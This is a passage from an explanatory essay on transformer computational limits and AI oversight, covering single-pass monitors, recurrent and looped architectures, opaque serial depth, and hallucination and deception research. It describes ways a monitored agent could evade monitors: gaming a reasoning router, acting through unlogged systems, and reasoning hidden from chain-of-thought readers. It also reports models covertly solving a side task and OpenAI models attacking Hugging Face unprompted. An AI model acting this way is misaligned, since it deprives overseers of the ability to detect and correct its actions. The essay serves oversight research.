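There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the ceiling. The puzzle needs no search, because repeatedly swapping any neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order relative to the target always gives a shortest solution. A fixed number of layers is enough to find such a pair and copy the list with the two items exchanged. A transformer with suitable weights can therefore solve the puzzle by writing out the steps, however many there are, until the text becomes too long for the model's precision or context.

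Training has produced transformers that can do comparable tasks. The eight-layer transformers that Brösamle and Eckstein trained on Sudoku performed well on search records of up to 16,384 tokens, without summaries. These models use ordinary softmax attention, so softmax attention can't impose a general limit of 20 or 30 steps. They were trained on 20 billion tokens, which is, at a rough estimate, hundreds of times as many as Llama-3.1-8B was trained on in the fine-tuning experiment.

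One pattern in the fine-tuning results supports Guo and colleagues' view that training lowers the basic error rate but not its growth. Training raised accuracy from 86.5% to 92.7% on puzzles of up to 10 swaps, but only from 6.4% to 6.6% on those of more than 40. Changing the mix of easy and hard training examples made little difference. However, they tested one small model on one set of 5,000 solutions, and they say larger experiments are needed to distinguish a lack of capacity from a lack of data.

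Differences between models are also evidence against a fixed ceiling. OpenAI's o3-mini had the longest horizon at 31 steps, ahead of the larger o3 at 29. Guo and colleagues suggest that o3-mini's reasoning strategy extended its horizon, but if a strategy can extend the horizon, the architecture does not determine it. Some reported horizons are also puzzling. Llama-3.3-70B has a longer horizon than GPT-4o (28 steps against 22) but solved fewer of the puzzles above 20 swaps (25% against 28%). For both results to hold, Llama's accuracy would have to collapse almost immediately after 28 steps.

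The study therefore gives good reason to use tools for long, exact tasks, but it doesn't show that the architecture makes them necessary. Its newest models date from late 2025, and the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini ran at medium effort, so the horizon of 19 to 31 steps may not apply to current models.

### Memory outside the model

A deterministic model that reads at most a fixed number of tokens has only finitely many possible inputs. Schuurmans (2023) points out in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* that this makes it a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, so it cannot carry out every algorithm, whatever its weights. Schuurmans removed this limit by giving Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, a memory it could read and write through simple software.

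In each cycle, the software fetches the next prompt from memory, fills in any stored values the prompt refers to and sends it to the model. The model's reply contains assignments, such as a new value for a memory cell, and the software stores them. One of these assignments specifies the next prompt.

With 15 such prompts, the system simulates a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The machine has 15 states and a tape of 0s and 1s. In its first state, for example, it moves right after reading either symbol, but a 0 also sends it to the second state. The model only has to work out which of two instructions applies. There are 30 combinations of state and symbol, so Schuurmans could check the model's replies to all of them. If the model always gives the same reply to the same prompt, those checks cover computations of any length.

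The result required no change to the model's weights. A table with 30 rows could replace Flan-U-PaLM in this system, so the model needs to do very little for the system to be universal. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proves that an existing language model can imitate a universal Turing machine by itself, without separate memory, if its chain of thought can grow without limit.

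External memory helps an overseer mainly by keeping each call short. A monitor can read one log entry at a time, together with a table of who currently has access, and return the updated table, so it never has to find an old entry in a long text. But it has to make the calls in order, so 2,000 entries at one second each would take more than half an hour. If the entries have a regular format, a program can do the same work in a fraction of a second.

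### Dividing a log among several models

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that divide a long input equally among several models, or agents. It measures the total number of tokens written, the length of the longest chain of tokens that depend on each other, and the number of messages between agents. The chain's length is a rough measure of how long the user waits.

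For N log entries and w agents, the three kinds of task they studied behave as follows, ignoring constant factors:

| Task | Example | Longest chain | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one entry | Which server does Ana administer? | Fixed | Fixed |
| State tracking | Who has access after all the swaps? | N/w + log w | w |
| k lookups in a row | Which database can the server of Ana's team reach? | k | k |

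Agents can easily divide the search for a log entry. Each searches its own part, and the one that finds the entry reports it. Adding agents also speeds up state tracking. With 2,000 swaps and 20 agents, each agent works through 100 swaps, and combining the results in pairs takes about five rounds. This cuts the longest chain of steps from about 2,000 to about 105. Most agents' parts of the log don't show who had access at the start, so each agent has to report the overall rearrangement its swaps produce rather than a list of names.

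Extra agents let the system read more text, but in the worst case they don't speed up a series of lookups where each depends on the previous answer. If one agent has the list of teams, another the list of servers and a third the list of databases, the second has to wait for the first agent's answer, and the third has to wait for the second's.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also proved that extra agents never reduce the total work by more than a constant factor, because a single agent can do each agent's work in turn, writing about as many tokens as the group did. Using several models can save time and allow longer inputs, but one model with enough written steps and enough context can solve any problem that the group can.

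Having agents vote on an answer is much less efficient than dividing the work among them. If agents each read a whole string of N bits, reason for about log N tokens and vote on its parity, the number of agents must grow exponentially with some power of N. N agents that combine their results in pairs can get the exact answer with a chain of about the same length. These proofs assume hard attention, so the voting result does not apply to every softmax transformer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues argue that hard attention is a reasonable model of fixed-precision softmax attention on long inputs.

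Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' experiments with two Llama 3 models mostly agreed with the theory. On parity, combining results in pairs was more accurate than voting, especially for long strings. On series of lookups, passing each answer to the next round usually beat voting. Voting sometimes did better when there were only four lookups, perhaps because each extra round was another chance to make a mistake. They also warn that if one manager has to read every agent's report, that manager faces the long-context problem again.

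### What single-pass monitors give up

A single-pass monitor outputs only a verdict, so it cannot call a tool, take notes or ask another model. All the limits on a single forward pass therefore apply to it. Software can still prepare its input, though. For example, a script could write the current permissions beside each log entry, so the monitor would only have to find one suspicious line instead of tracking permissions through the log. This takes much less compute than having the monitor reason, but someone has to know in advance which state matters.

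Comparisons of the same model with and without reasoning give an idea of what a quick verdict costs. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tested legal reasoning at three levels of difficulty, *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) used a set of reasoning problems, and *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used the admission test for American law schools:

| Test | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
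|---|---|---|---|
| Legal reasoning, middle level | Qwen3 | 30% | 79% |
| Legal reasoning, hardest level | Qwen3 | 0% | 34% |
| Reasoning problems | Qwen3-14B | 14% | 52% |
| Law school admission test | GPT-5 | 94% | 99% |
| Law school admission test | Claude Opus 4 | 91% | 99% |

The admission test had only 77 questions. On a larger set of 1,037, reasoning added 3.4 points for GPT-5 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. Claude's gain came almost entirely from questions on logical reasoning rather than reading comprehension. Strong models can therefore answer short questions well without writing out their reasoning. On the harder legal tasks, Qwen3 depended heavily on written reasoning, using about 9,600 tokens per question at the middle level and 15,700 at the hardest.

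AI judges, which choose the better of two answers, also tend to benefit from reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning raised accuracy by 10.5 points using 1.82 times the computation, while adding seven worked examples to the prompt raised it by 4.5 points using 8.16 times the computation.

The average hides large differences between subjects. In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most in maths and coding, where a judge has to check individual steps. It helped little with questions of safety and knowledge, and sometimes lowered accuracy. In some of those cases, reasoning led the judge to give weight to irrelevant considerations.

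Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a router that selects which pairs of answers the judge should reason about, to maximize accuracy within a fixed compute limit. To prepare the router for unfamiliar inputs, they gave extra weight in training to examples on which it made mistakes or used too much compute. An overseer could use a similar router to reserve reasoning for difficult logs. But a monitored agent that could predict the router's choices might make a harmful log look routine, so that it was checked without reasoning.

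Accuracy can also be the wrong measure for a monitor. If nearly all logs are harmless, even a small rate of false alarms can overwhelm the people who investigate them. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, therefore measured what share of unsafe texts a classifier catches when it may flag at most 1% of safe ones. The classifier's version without reasoning is a single-pass monitor, since it takes the verdict from the model's probabilities for the next token.

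Reasoning made a fine-tuned Llama classifier more accurate overall. But at a strict threshold, where it flagged about 1% of safe texts, the classifier caught only 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning, compared with 40.0% without. If 100 of 100,000 transcripts were harmful, it would catch about 14 of them with reasoning and 40 without, with about 1,000 false alarms in each case. At its ordinary threshold, the classifier with reasoning would catch 77, but with more than 15,000 false alarms.

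The difference arises because a model tends to become nearly certain of its verdict as it reasons, whether or not the verdict is right. In one example, the estimated probability that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during reasoning. With so many mistakes near 100%, no threshold can separate them from correct alarms.

In a test of whether answers about COVID-19 were faithful to a source text, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of the unfaithful answers without reasoning and 70.6% with it, with at most 1% false alarms. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning caught 79.2%. Chegini and colleagues found that across their hallucination tests, this average generally matched or beat the better of the two methods.

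These safety tests use prompts, answers and short source texts, not logs with thousands of dependent changes. Their results support using single-pass monitors as a first filter for visibly harmful text, but a good score is not evidence that a monitor can answer questions such as who has access after a long series of swaps.

### What scaffolding leaves in place

Some problems, such as checking large sets of unrestricted logical statements, stay hard even for the best known programs. For other questions, no general method exists. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. So no monitor can decide, for every program an agent writes, whether running it will ever delete a certain file. An overseer can still run the program in isolation for a limited time, or refuse any program that is too complicated to analyse.

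Errors can still build up over a long series of tool calls. Even with an exact search program, the models in Guo and colleagues' main test failed on 6–24% of the longer puzzles because they made mistakes in formatting, reading or copying. In their records of written reasoning, the error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Scaffolding can reduce this problem by having a program check each result before the next step, since a written step is usually easy to check.

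Turning plain language into a formal query is harder to check. Suppose entry 7 of the access log said "Give Dan Cleo's access" instead of telling the agent to swap their rights. If this means moving the access, only Eve has it at the end, but if it means copying it, Cleo has it too. A program will execute either reading correctly, and its exact output may make a wrong reading look more trustworthy. Asking two models to translate the entry separately would reveal some ambiguities, but not those that both models resolve in the same wrong way.

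More computation cannot recover a fact that the record leaves out. If an agent grants itself access through a system that keeps no log, the overseer sees the same record as if the agent had done nothing. A monitor that relies only on that record must give the same verdict in both cases, with or without tools.

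## Would another architecture remove the limits, and what would oversight lose?

No fixed-depth transformer can track swaps among five accounts through a log of any length in one pass unless TC0 = NC1. Some other architectures can, either by carrying a hidden state from token to token or by running their layers more times as the log grows. But a model with enough hidden steps could also plan at length without writing anything an overseer could read.

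### Recurrent layers that can swap

A recurrent layer keeps a fixed set of numbers, its state, and updates them at every token. In a simple state-space model such as Mamba, each number h follows roughly

h_t = a_t · h_(t−1) + b_t

where a_t lies between 0 and 1, and both a_t and b_t depend on the layer's input at token t but not on the state. Starting from zero, the state after three tokens is

a₃a₂b₁ + a₃b₂ + b₃

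No term in this sum depends on an earlier state, so a threshold circuit can compute all the products at once and then add them in constant depth. A fixed number of these layers therefore stays inside TC0, as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal proved in 2024. Mozer and colleagues therefore warn that recurrence is not enough for state tracking, because its most popular form cannot do it.

Each number in such a layer changes separately. A value can fade or grow, but it can't move to another slot, as a swap requires. DeltaNet, another kind of recurrent layer, can mix the slots. Suppose the state has one number for Ana and one for Cleo, with 1 meaning access and 0 meaning none. At the entry "swap Ana and Cleo", the layer picks the direction k = (1, −1)/√2 and a strength c, and computes

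new h = h − c · (h·k) k

where h·k is the dot product. The result depends on c:

| Strength c | If Ana had access (1, 0) | If Cleo had access (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

With c = 1, the layer loses the information about who had access, and with c = 2, it swaps the two accounts. The original DeltaNet keeps c between 0 and 1. In 2024, Grazzi and colleagues proposed letting c go up to 2, a tiny change to the code. With five slots, the same formula can swap any two of five accounts, so the layer can do a task that is complete for NC1. A rearrangement that moves all five accounts at once can take four swaps, and the 2025 DeltaProduct design applies several of these updates per token.

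In practice c stays slightly below 2. With c = 1.998, each swap shrinks the difference between the two slots by 0.2%, so after 1,000 swaps about 14% of it is left. The state still shows who has access, but rounding errors matter more as the log gets longer.

Each DeltaNet update multiplies the state by a matrix, and a computer can multiply these matrices in pairs, as in the tree method for swaps. So n updates need only about log₂ n rounds, and training can process a long text in parallel. Older recurrent networks apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, which generally rules out this shortcut. Mozer and colleagues argue that tracking state indefinitely under arbitrary update rules requires training to process the text in order, which is slow.

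### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it outputs a token. If the number of loops is fixed, it is equivalent to a deeper transformer with repeated weights, so it stays in TC0. If the number of loops grows logarithmically with the length of the log, the model can follow swaps. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, doubling the length of the log requires four more layers, which a looped model can add without new weights.

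Looping still doesn't allow indefinite tracking for every kind of update. Mozer and colleagues point out that each new state has to sit higher in the stack than the one before. To remove this limit, a deep layer at one token has to pass its result to a shallow layer at a later token. Chain of thought does this by writing the result as text. A direct connection between the layers would do it without text, so the model could carry on a long computation that nobody can read.

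### Olmo Hybrid

Recurrent layers struggle to copy or recall details from long texts because their state has a fixed size. Attention does both well, so several recent models combine the two kinds of layer. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) compared one such model with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer of nearly the same size trained with a similar recipe.

Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers use attention limited to a window of nearby tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these with Gated DeltaNet layers, which can also let the whole state fade and allow c to go up to 2. Every fourth layer still uses attention. Olmo Hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters, compared with 6.8 billion for Olmo 3, and was trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. Each Gated DeltaNet layer stores about 1 megabyte during text generation, compared with 16 megabytes for the layer it replaces.

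Merrill and colleagues prove that combining attention with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer, makes it possible to do some tasks related to running code that neither can do alone. For example, a program might swap a few variables many times and then use one of them to look up an item in a long list. The recurrent layer is suited to tracking the swaps, while attention is suited to the lookup.

Olmo Hybrid also needed 49% fewer training tokens to match Olmo 3's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 35% fewer to match its prediction error on web text. It was worse at code after the initial stage of training, but after the next stage it led in all five main groups of tests, though by less than one point in code.

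The largest gain was on RULER, a test of long-text abilities. At 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and Olmo Hybrid 85.0. However, the hybrid was also adapted to long texts with a different method. With the same method as Olmo 3, it scored 76.9, so the architecture change accounts for perhaps 6 of the 14 points. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher than the hybrid.

These results are good evidence that hybrids train more efficiently, though the two models also differed in some later training data and settings. They are weak evidence about state tracking, which most of these tests hardly require. In the StateBench experiments, a pretrained hybrid with 7 billion parameters did no better than chance on swaps. The new architecture allows weights that can track swaps, but ordinary pretraining may not produce them. Some other hybrids, including Qwen3-Next and Kimi Linear, use Gated DeltaNet without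 the higher limit on c, so their recurrent layers can't swap in this way.

### Measuring hidden steps

A fixed-depth transformer can do only a limited number of steps in one pass, so on a task that needs more, it has to write down some of its reasoning, where a monitor can read it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as a model's opaque serial depth, which is the length of the longest chain of operations the model can carry out between one readable point and the next.

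Counting layers would be simpler, but designers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead break the model down into gates that take at most two numbers each. Adding four numbers then takes two levels of gates, and adding n numbers takes about log₂ n. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

1. The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which adds 2 to the depth.
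2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the function again, which adds 1 + 2 + 1 = 4.
3. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which adds 1 + 2 = 3.

The total is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 family of open models, the depth of one pass at the maximum text length ranges from 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Doubling the text length adds only 20 to the larger figure. These are upper bounds, because another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps.

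The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that developers can apply before training. A point counts as readable if the model first learned to produce human-understandable content there, such as text or code, if it has no invented symbols to output there, and if nobody has modified it to treat the text as some other kind of data. For a standard transformer, their version of the measure comes to about

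L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is the width, S is the text length in tokens and the brackets mean rounding up. A 32-layer model of width 4,096 that reads 131,072 tokens has a depth of 32 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 2,624. Doubling the width adds 128, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. (The two papers allow different gates, so their figures are not comparable.)

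By this measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly in recent years. A longer chain of thought doesn't raise it, because every written token is a readable point. Other designs can raise it a great deal:

| Design | Can it follow swaps of five accounts in logs of any length? | Opaque serial depth, compared with a similar transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Not unless TC0 = NC1 | Moderately higher |
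| DeltaNet with c up to 2 | Yes | Moderately higher, and more so than Mamba |
| Transformer looped k times | Yes, if k grows with the logarithm of the log's length | About k times |
| Latent reasoning with m hidden steps | Yes, if m is large enough | About m times |

In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal vectors back into its first layer instead of writing a token. Sheffield and colleagues' main example is COCONUT, a 2024 method from Meta. If the 32-layer model took 1,000 such steps, its depth would be about 2.6 million, more than 150 times that of any open model that reasons in text.

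DeltaNet's place in this table is good news for oversight. It removes the limit on tracking swaps, yet its hidden depth grows only slowly with the length of the text, because of the shortcut for multiplying matrices. Looping also increases hidden depth only modestly if the number of loops is small. But one variant lets early loops read what later loops stored for previous tokens, so its hidden depth grows in proportion to the length of the text.

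Sheffield and colleagues acknowledge that opaque serial depth gives one recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a misleadingly high score because of some long calculations that use very little compute. The measure also doesn't account for whether a model's chain of thought makes sense, so it stays the same if training turns that text into gibberish.

### What models do without writing

Opaque serial depth is an upper bound on how much unwritten reasoning a model could do, but it doesn't measure how much the model has learned to do. Training can teach a model to fit several steps of reasoning into one pass without changing its depth, so researchers also test models that have to answer immediately.

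The results have recently jumped. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports tests of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, on 37 benchmarks without any chain of thought ("CoT"). These are some of its scores, alongside those of the earlier GPT-5.5:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Series of lookups, each depending on the last | 63% | 100% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
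| Abstract pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |

Astra made no mistakes even with ten lookups in a row. This does not contradict any theorem, because a few dozen layers could be enough for ten lookups. Astra had a different prompt from GPT-5.5, one designed to discourage hidden planning, which may explain a little of the difference.

The results can also be expressed as a time horizon, the time a person would need for tasks that the model gets right half the time. The UK's AI Security Institute measured this for competition maths without written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

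*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar range for its wider set of tasks, between 8 minutes and an hour, but this estimate is fragile. Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks, and the set has few long tasks, so the data hardly show where its performance drops. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks, and assuming Astra would score zero on them, reduced the direct estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. At 80% reliability instead of 50%, the horizon was only about a minute and a half. The scores on individual tasks are firmer evidence of progress than any of these times.

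Still, progress has been much faster than the same researchers expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### Did Astra's architecture cause the jump?

Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that part of Astra is a looped transformer (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…*). A looped model does more computation before each token, as a model with more layers would, but it can still write a chain of thought. Looping therefore doesn't make the final answer the only readable output, although Kahn describes looped models that way.

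OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, because those may have been shallower than GPT-4. They consider the public evidence consistent with depth being a significant cause of Astra's lower monitorability (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from what the model writes).

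A related problem is Astra's greater control over what appears in its chain of thought. When the chain was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to write it 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture did not cause this. It found that the control increased along with the ability to answer without reasoning, but it had not yet found the cause.

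Serial depth can't fully explain Astra's unwritten reasoning. Putting the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition maths problem raised Astra's accuracy by about 12 percentage points. This filler adds parallel computation but no serial depth, so at least some of the problems Astra failed without it did not need more steps in sequence. Better training is another plausible cause of the jump, and outsiders can't separate these causes without knowing more about how OpenAI built the model.

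When a model gets better at reasoning without writing its steps down, a monitor has less to read, whatever caused the improvement. OpenAI attributes most of the fall in Astra's monitorability to shorter, less informative chains of thought. When Astra wrote longer ones, monitors did almost as well with it as with GPT-5.6 Sol on most tasks.

Another of OpenAI's tests suggests that models still have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough. Researchers told Astra to solve a maths problem secretly while doing a programming job. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that saw its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. Evading a monitor is therefore easiest on tasks that fit into a single pass, and the range of such tasks is growing.

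### Should reasoning stay in text?

Mozer and colleagues argue for moving reasoning out of text. They consider written thoughts a wasteful way to keep track of a situation, especially for inferences that people make without noticing. For example, when Gemma 2 9B, another Google model, read a story about fishing, the meaning of "bank" became clear only in its deep layers. Its shallow layers could not use that result when the model read later words, and it sometimes fell back on the wrong meaning. Writing "this is a river bank" would fix the problem, but Mozer and colleagues call that a cop-out and want recurrent connections to solve it instead.

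There are commercial reasons too. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for competitors to copy a model by training on its written reasoning.

Those who want models to keep reasoning in text give more weight to what that text reveals. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who like Mozer and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, want models with high serial depth but low opaque serial depth, meaning models that reason at length but frequently write out readable steps.

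The two sides disagree partly about whether people could learn to read hidden states directly. Other Google DeepMind researchers have argued that they can often work out what the hidden vectors represent in DiffusionGemma, a model that drafts and revises text in parallel. Sheffield and colleagues welcome such work but doubt that it can fully replace readable reasoning, and expect it to get less effective as models grow. Pachocki expects monitoring chains of thought to get harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, keeping models shallow would preserve only some of what overseers can now see.

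Several critics told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard with precise technical specifications. Such a standard could include opaque serial depth. Sheffield and colleagues suggest that companies with secret architectures report this depth as a multiple of a public model's, which would reveal a large move towards hidden reasoning without disclosing the design.

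A standard could also allow monitors more hidden depth than the agents they watch. A single-pass monitor writes no reasoning, so giving it DeltaNet layers or a few extra loops wouldn't remove any text that overseers now read, and could help it follow long logs. The case for keeping hidden depth low is strongest for agents that act on their own for hours, because they have the most opportunity to plan with it.

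## Are hallucination, deception and prompt injection built into the architecture?

No known theorem shows that transformers in particular must make up facts, deceive their users or obey instructions hidden in a document. The best-known proof that hallucination is inevitable covers every computer program, so changing the architecture would not avoid it. Training has reduced all three failures but has not eliminated them. Prompt injection is the most closely tied to the architecture, because a standard transformer receives its instructions and the text it should work on in the same form.

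### A proof that covers every program

A language model hallucinates when it states a plausible falsehood as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that no language model can be entirely free of this. They start from three premises:

1. A language model is a program that returns an answer to every question.
2. Every question has exactly one right answer, and some program can compute all the right answers.
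3. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gets at least one question wrong.

The proof is a diagonal argument. List the models, list the questions, and choose the right answers so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
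| Model B | yes | **no** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **yes** |
| Right answer | no | yes | no |

The same trick works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. Each stage of a model's training is a separate entry. The list can include every model that runs in polynomial time, and therefore every language model in use. If questions can have many possible answers, the right answer to the nth question can be chosen to differ from the answers of all the first n models, so every model on the list is wrong on infinitely many questions.

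This result holds for all weights and relies on no unproved conjecture. But it doesn't depend on layers or attention, and Xu and colleagues say it holds for any architecture. It also has little to do with the facts people ask about, because we chose the right answers in the table to contradict the models, whereas the capital of France stays the same whatever a model says. By the second premise, for any fixed set of right answers, some program gets every answer right. The theorem therefore rules out only a model that would be right in every conceivable world, which is more than users need.

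Xu and colleagues also count any wrong output as a hallucination, including a failure to finish a huge calculation. One of their examples is listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 100, the list has about 10^30 entries, so no model can write it out, but a model that declines to try has not told the user anything false.

The theorem also gives no error rate, and a lookup table can hold the answers to any finite set of questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that although some errors must remain, they can be very rare.

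Xu and colleagues concede that their main theorem does not apply to models that can consult outside knowledge, and that a model that never answers never hallucinates. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore examines how many questions a model can answer if it must never be wrong.

Suppose a model has to predict whether a program will print 0 or 1 when it stops, and may reply "I don't know". We can write a program that runs the model on its own code and prints the opposite of the prediction, or 0 if the model abstains. A model that is never wrong has to abstain here, even though the program then prints 0. But a model could run each program for a million steps and abstain on those that are still running. It would never be wrong, and with more steps it would answer more questions.

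### Why training rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace hallucination to statistics and to the way developers grade models. In their statistical analysis, they show that a base model, which has only learned to predict text, will produce some errors even if its training data contains none.

The proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Make a test in which half the statements come from the training distribution and half are random errors. Use the language model to mark the test, calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If m is the share of the test that it marks wrongly, then the share of the model's own statements that are false is at least

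2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is the difference between how often training statements and the model's own statements are above the threshold. The bound follows in four steps:

1. Each half of the test counts equally, so 2m is the share of random errors above the threshold plus the share of training statements at or below it.
2. The model writes each error above the threshold with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it writes these errors at least as often as they turn up among random errors.
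3. Training statements are at or below the threshold at most δ more often than the model's own statements are.
4. The model's own statements at or below the threshold are either errors or valid statements, and the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|.

Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. So a well-trained base model makes errors wherever it can't tell true statements from false ones.

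Birthdays are an example, because no pattern predicts them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, many other birthdays probably don't appear at all, and a base model will guess at them. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates per person, Kalai and colleagues prove that the error rate is almost certainly at least

0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If δ is zero, the bound comes to about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million, so it is well above zero for training sets of realistic size. However, it treats the model only as a probability distribution, so it would also apply to a recurrent network. Kalai and colleagues also say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system that answers from a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, and later training can move a language model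 toward this behavior.

They do give one example of an architectural error. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from the previous two. After "she lost it and was completely out of" or "he lost it and was completely out of", those two words are "out of", so the model can't determine whether to continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If both openings are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time. No training could fix this, but a transformer can use the whole sentence.

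The second part of their argument is that when a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With t = 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so guessing improves the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

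*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would not adopt it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers.

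Without the method, all four models, which date from 2025, scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was three points, so they would have done better to answer nothing. A negative score means that more than a quarter of the answers they gave were wrong, even though the instructions stated the penalty. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewarding "I don't know" during training can substantially reduce wrong answers without much loss of performance, especially in larger models.

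Abstaining can still mean losing many correct answers. In a simulation in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), cutting the hallucination rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the correct answers, even though the model was well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched its accuracy on average. Calibration isn't enough for useful abstention because a model that is right on 75% of questions and 75% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

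It's also unclear how much of the problem comes from grading. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate them experimentally. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to answer both kinds, but the honest reply to each is different.

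The definition of truth is another weak point in this line of work. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala defines a fact as anything the source documents could contain. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it made a true statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that statements are already divided into valid ones and errors.

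### Training against deception and sycophancy

No theorem on computation covers deception or sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). A depth limit would also be an odd explanation for either, since a model that abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees has already computed that answer.

The best evidence that training can reduce these failures comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods to reduce ten failures in open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The ten included hallucination, deception, prompt injection, sycophancy, power seeking and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success).

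Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods and shared their results, and each method had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, so most methods trained the model on its own outputs. For each of three to five benchmarks, the researchers measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed:

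(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

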